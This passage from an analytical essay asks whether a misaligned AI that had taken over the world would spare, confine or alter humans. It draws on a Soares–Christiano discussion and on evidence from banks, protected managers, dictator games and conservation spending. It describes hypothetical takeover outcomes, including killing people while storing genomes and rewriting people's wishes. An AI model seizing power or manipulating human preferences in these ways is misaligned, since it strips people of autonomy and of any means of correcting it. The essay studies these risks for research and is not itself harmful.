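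*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, similarly argues that a superintelligence could optimise the world without imposing its values on everything in it, because non-coercion is itself a possible aim. Weaker minds would then keep some autonomy because they already exist, even if the AI could create better ones. The essay compares this to physics, which governs every detail of people's bodies without making their decisions for them. It also predicts that an AI that did give humanity a small amount of matter would use that matter extremely well, since skill and technology would no longer be scarce.

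Respect for autonomy is a narrow target in that it rules out almost everything an AI could do to people, but the rule "ask them, and stop if they object" states it in a few words. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They write in the supplement that nobody would have to list all human values, because engineers could in principle build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to do. They doubt that present methods, which grow AIs without anyone understanding how they work inside, could reliably produce such an aim.

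Soares replied to the point about unwelcome help that he worried less about people who hate what the AI offers than about people who accept it one step at a time. If an AI can change what people want, asking them is useful only before the change, because someone it has altered to enjoy captivity will sincerely say that they enjoy it. Strict non-interference avoids this problem, but it would also permit the dictator in the simulation. An AI that wanted to protect people from one another would need some idea of fair government, which it might get wrong.

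Christiano was describing how humans would treat a weaker species, as he said when Soares turned the discussion to other minds. He defended humans as an example of real kindness, but that doesn't show an AI would be kind in the same way. Training may well teach an AI to ask people what they want, because developers reward it for following instructions. But an AI that took power against people's wishes must respect their autonomy weakly, if at all, or only after securing its control.

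Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought preferences about existing agents might be a common result of haphazard drives, and that this plausibly supported a probability of at least one in a thousand. He wasn't sure where he would end up. His main guess was still that people would simply die, but he doubted he would go above 90% confidence.

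This concession may not be good news. Another participant said that, for purely selfish reasons, they might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on whatever mixture of desires it had about humans.

### The kind, the person and the person's wishes

People who say that an AI might "care about humans" could mean that it cares about the human species, about the individuals now alive, or about whether those individuals get what they want. An AI with no rivals would have to do different things in each case.

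| What the AI slightly wants | The least it has to do | What security changes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans as a kind to exist | Store genomes and records, and make new people later | It can make whatever version of humans it prefers |
| Existing individuals to continue | Keep each of them alive, in any condition | It can afford to keep them, and also to confine or alter them |
| Existing individuals to get what they want | Leave them what they need and respect their refusals | It can afford to do this, but it can also change their wants |

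An AI that cares only about humanity as a species has almost no reason to spare any particular person. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant described how a stingy superintelligence could restart humanity when convenient, using genetic data, internet archives to restore the culture, and a society of AIs pretending to be human to raise the first generation. The participant noted that this would preserve humanity's future but kill everyone now living. Another participant thought that AIs trained on human writing would probably value humans in the abstract, but might or might not value specific people.

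An AI could satisfy such a preference with almost no spare resources. The genomes of ten thousand people would fit on one large hard drive, so a faction could easily store them even in the middle of a war. Winning would only free it to recreate humans and change them in ways it considered improvements. The creatures in AI 2027 are an extreme example of what those changes might produce.

Slack matters much more to an AI that wants existing individuals to continue, because it has to spare them before it has won. But that preference doesn't cover their condition, so the AI could satisfy it by putting everyone in a permanent coma or never letting Soares's baby grow up. It would also have to decide how much it could change someone before they became a different person, and it might allow far more change than Greenblatt's rule, which requires informed consent.

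Existing individuals benefit most from the AI's spare resources if it wants them to get what they want, because it can give them a habitable Earth and then leave them alone. The remaining danger is that an AI that only wants people to have satisfied preferences could replace their wishes with simpler ones that are easier to satisfy. People are protected only if the AI cares about the wishes they had before it interfered and those they later form without its manipulation.

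Christiano's pseudokind AI therefore has a particular version of the last preference in the table. Evidence that AIs value "human lives" doesn't show that they have this preference, because a model that chooses to save more people in a questionnaire might have any of the three.

An AI with no rivals left can also act more easily on its other preferences about people. During a contest, a faction that relies on human workers needs their present skills and has no time to redesign them. After the contest, altering people takes far fewer resources than keeping them alive. Suppose that keeping everyone alive takes one billionth of the AI's resources, and altering them takes another hundredth of a billionth. If the AI mildly prefers people to be more grateful, and would give up a fiftieth of a billionth of its resources for that, it would alter everyone.

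An equally weak objection to altering people would stop the AI from doing it. Leaving them as they are takes no resources beyond those the AI already uses on them, so in this example any aversion worth more than a hundredth of a billionth would be enough. An AI with no preference about how people should be wouldn't change them either. Whether a hegemon that spares people also alters them therefore depends on which of its tiny preferences about them is stronger, and its wealth and security don't affect that.

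A lack of rivals does make it harder for anyone to escape or correct a mistake. If one of several factions under a treaty started altering its humans, another faction that cared might take in refugees or bargain with it for a different arrangement. People who dislike how a hegemon is altering them have nowhere to go, and a few alterations may be enough to remove that dislike.

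## How people and firms use power that no one contests

Nobody has seen a hegemon choose what to do with its spare resources, but people and firms have held smaller kinds of uncontested power. A bank with no competitors can hire whom it likes, a manager whom nobody can remove can run a factory as he likes, and a volunteer asked to divide money in an experiment can keep it all. If the argument from slack is right, people and firms in these positions should act on minor preferences they would otherwise have to give up.

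### Employers without competitors

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that employers who dislike hiring some group of people lose profit by acting on that dislike, and that competition should eventually drive them out of business. He also thought they could survive indefinitely where they faced little competition, as Black explains in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (1999).

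Suppose a bank needs 100 clerks. Men cost $500 a week, and equally good women cost $450, so an owner who hires only men spends an extra $5,000 a week. In a town where competition limits each bank's profit to $2,000 a week, this bank goes bankrupt. If it is the only bank in town and could make $20,000 a week, the owner can hire only men and still make $15,000. In the earlier inequality, *c* is $5,000 in both towns, but *r* is the whole bank in the competitive town.

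Ashenfelter and Hannan (1986), in *Sex Discrimination and Product Market Competition*, compared American banks and found that they tended to employ fewer women where a few banks had more of the market. Studying a single industry avoided comparisons between very different businesses, such as steelworks and shops. But a town with only two banks may differ from one with twenty in other ways, including its attitudes to working women.

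Comparing the same places before and after a change avoids much of this problem. Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited American banks' entry into new markets, and states gradually lifted the limits over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) found that men's wages in banking then fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%. If women had been earning 60 cents for every dollar a man earned, they would have earned 66 cents afterwards. The protected banks seem to have been sharing their extra profits with their staff, mostly the men. Black also argues that rising imports may have reduced discrimination against women in manufacturing.

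These employers might have favoured men without disliking women. Men may have held the jobs with the most bargaining power, and so had the most to lose when profits shrank. Whichever explanation is right, women did worse when their employers were secure and had the slack to act on their preferences.

*Rent Sharing and Gender Discrimination in Collegiate Athletics* reports a similar result outside banking, in American college sports. An arrangement called the Bowl Championship Series gave some colleges more market power, and the paper found that a larger market share reduced the number of women relative to men among coaches.

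There is less support for Becker's prediction that competition would remove employers who discriminate. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, found that among factories with a lot of market power, those that employed more women made more profit, which suggests that the others were losing money by avoiding women. But the discriminating employers didn't grow more slowly, and non-discriminators didn't buy them out. This fits Christiano's view that selection against small losses is weak. Competition acts slowly on a firm that grows by 7% a year, though, because the firm takes about ten years to double. It could act much faster on AIs whose industry doubled every month.

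Competition among banks helped women because women were worth more to a bank than they cost. A faction of AIs would lose that reason to keep people once machines could do people's work, so the banking evidence doesn't show that humans would be safer among competing AIs.

### Managers whom nobody could remove

In the 1980s, managers of American companies worried about hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed laws that made a buyer wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed in advance. Buyers often financed takeovers by selling those assets, so the delay gave managers something close to a veto.

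Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they feel safer. A state's law covers companies legally registered there, wherever their factories are. So they could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by one registered in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected. The full comparison used about 224,000 yearly factory records from 1976 to 1995.

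| Outcome | Average level | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | $7.61 an hour | Up 1.3% |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a factory in a given year | 9% | Down 2.5 percentage points |
| Chance that a company has just built or bought a factory | 6.5% | Down 1.9 percentage points |
| Return on capital | 21% | Down 0.8 percentage points |
| Size of the company | About 12 factories | No clear change |

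Office workers did better than factory workers. Their wages rose by about 4%, and head offices employed about 10% more of them. The factories also became slightly less productive than others in their industries, and the gap was larger after two years than after one.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers protected from takeovers closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones. They had expected that these managers might expand their firms, as many economists assumed. They called the pattern the "quiet life", which the economist John Hicks had described as the best of all monopoly profits. The finding supports the idea that an agent might expand less once it feels safe, which would leave more room for humans. But managers avoid closing factories because it means arguing with unions and laying people off. An AI may not find conflict or hard work unpleasant, since the drives that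 make people want rest came from having bodies.

Kindness may explain some of the higher wages, but Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that managers might also have been paying to avoid conflict with their workers or to get better colleagues. The people who gained most worked in the head offices, close to the managers. If an AI with no rivals behaved like these managers, it might spend its spare resources on whatever it dealt with every day, which would probably be other AIs.

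The managers were also spending other people's money. In one sample of large public companies that the paper cites, 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company. A raise that cost the company $100 in profits therefore cost each of those executives less than $5. An AI with no rivals would lose the whole $100, so it would need a stronger preference to give the same amount.

Later researchers have questioned whether the laws made managers any safer. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that a law's effect depends on the company's existing defences, other laws and court decisions, and that some companies had influenced the laws that protected them. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much* uses newer statistical methods and finds little evidence that the laws reliably changed what companies did. The legal reason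 it gives is that boards could already defend themselves at short notice with a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy cheap shares when a hostile buyer acquires too many. Most managers may therefore have been about equally safe before and after the laws.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had some evidence that the anti-takeover laws mattered, since buyers fought them in court and share prices fell by about half a per cent when states announced them. Their wage result was less certain, and became statistically insignificant when they compared only companies in states that eventually passed a law. If the laws changed nothing, we can't learn from the study how protection from takeover affects managers. The banking evidence is the better guide because it doesn't depend on these laws.

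### Dividing money with someone who can't respond

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets them share as much as they like with a stranger, who has no say. The giver's position is closer to a hegemon's than a company's is, because the giver has no rivals and nothing to fear from the stranger. People offer noticeably less in this game than in a related one where the stranger can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Some of their generosity in the related game is therefore meant to avoid rejection.

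*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined 616 variants of the game from 129 papers. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half, and 5% gave everything.

Some of this generosity may be for show. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in the 1990s that people gave about half as much when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. The setup may also have encouraged giving, since someone who receives money and an envelope for sharing it can guess what the experiment is about.

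In 2007, the economist John List ran an experiment in which one player, the dictator, decided how to divide money with another player who had no say. Each player got $5, the dictator got another $5 to divide, and 71% of dictators gave something. When List also let dictators take $1 from the other player, only 35% gave anything. When they could take all $5, about 10% gave, and on average dictators took about half of it. When both players had earned their money, few dictators gave anything, but most left the other player's money alone.

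Engel's analysis found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann checked his analysis in 2014 and confirmed most of his results, but they thought he had coded this option wrongly. After they corrected the coding, the option to take substantially reduced giving, as List had found.

A hegemon is always in the version of the game where it can take everything, so the 28% average is far too optimistic a guide. The version with earned money is more encouraging, because humans would only be asking an AI to leave them what they already have. But people learn to respect earnings from one another and under laws against theft, which an AI that had just taken over the world would already have broken.

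The games show that many people care much more about strangers than the argument from slack requires. They can't show whether the rest care slightly or not at all, because nobody can give a stranger a billionth of $10, which is a millionth of a cent.

Experimenters have also tried larger sums to see whether people give a fixed amount or a fixed share. In most of these experiments, the share they give falls only a little as the stakes rise, which is closer to a proportional preference. But the stakes rarely exceed a few hundred dollars, and a hegemon might become a trillion times richer than when it took power, which is far beyond the range of any experiment.

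### Whether power changes what people want

Under the five premises, *v* is the same before and after victory. But power might change *v* in people, as the saying that power corrupts suggests.

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) proposed that power mostly brings out the aims people already have. They compared students who mainly attended to other people's needs with students who kept track of what each side owed. In one experiment, each student sat in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair, then chose how much of a set of tasks to do and how much to leave for another participant who was running late. In the professor's chair, students who attended to others' needs took on more of the work, and those who kept track of debts left more for the other person.

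In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues similarly found that power made people less selfish if being moral was important to how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it wasn't. Both results fit the evidence from banks, where a lack of competition seems to have let employers act on whatever preferences they had.

But psychologists now have less confidence in experiments that rely on small cues such as a chair. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed walkers automatically and failed to reproduce Bargh's best-known result, that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age. A large group of laboratories led by Charles Ebersole (2016) failed to reproduce a finding that people who recall having power become worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. That finding had been evidence that power makes people care less about others, so the failed replication also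 weakens the case that power corrupts.

Even if Chen's result is correct, a student in a professor's chair doesn't have secure power, because the professor will be back in an hour and the experimenters are watching.

### How humans treat other animals

Humanity comes closest to having uncontested power in its relations with other animals, because no animal can challenge its control of the land. We can therefore use those relations to roughly check Christiano's claim that people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want.

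In *Financing Nature* (2020), Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019. World output that year was about $87 trillion, so the share was around 0.15%, or 1,500 millionths. Much of the money protects clean water, fish stocks and other things that people need. Even if only one dollar in a hundred was spent for the animals' own sake, that would still be 15 millionths of world output, so Christiano's claim easily passes this test.

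Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that wild mammals have about a sixth of the total mass they had before humans spread across the world, and that farm animals now outweigh them by about 14 to one. Farms cover nearly half of all habitable land. Deutz and colleagues estimated that governments spend two to four times as much on subsidies that damage nature as the world spends on protecting it.

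These facts are compatible because protecting wild animals is expensive for humans. Deutz and colleagues estimate that stopping their decline would take between $722 billion and $967 billion a year, or about 1% of world output (*c*). Humans are willing to give up around 0.15% (*v*), so *v* is less than *c*. For a hegemon, *c*, the share of its resources needed to keep humans alive, would probably be under a billionth. If it devoted the same share of its resources to humans as humans devote to conservation, it would be using more than a million times what it needed to.

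That comparison is the best support in human behaviour for the hope that slight kindness is enough. But it depends on the AI having something like human kindness, which is the point in dispute. People evolved among other mammals, and they respond to large eyes and crying young. Some of what they spend on animals also comes from laws against cruelty and the disapproval of neighbours, and an AI with no rivals would face neither.

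Rivalry between humans has sometimes had the effect that the argument from slack predicts. Before the First World War, several hundred European bison lived wild in the Białowieża forest, on what is now the border between Poland and Belarus. Soldiers and hungry poachers killed them during the war and the disorder that followed, and the last one there died in 1919. The species survived because zoos and private parks had kept some bison, and in peacetime breeders rebuilt it from about fifty of these animals. Bison now live in the forest again.

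Most conservation money protects species, like the bison, rather than individual animals. To save rare seabirds, conservationists poison the rats on their islands, and they shoot goats that eat rare plants. The rats gain nothing from this concern for nature, and an AI might care about humanity in the same way, as a species rather than as individuals.

Farm animals show what can happen when a secure species has a use for a weaker one. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many chickens spend their lives in crowded sheds. As countries grow richer, their people usually eat more meat, even though they can better afford to treat animals well. Some pay extra for free-range eggs, but greater wealth has done far more to increase the number of animals in sheds than to improve their conditions. Humans would probably be better off than chickens in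 one respect, because an AI that can build whatever it needs is less likely to want their bodies.
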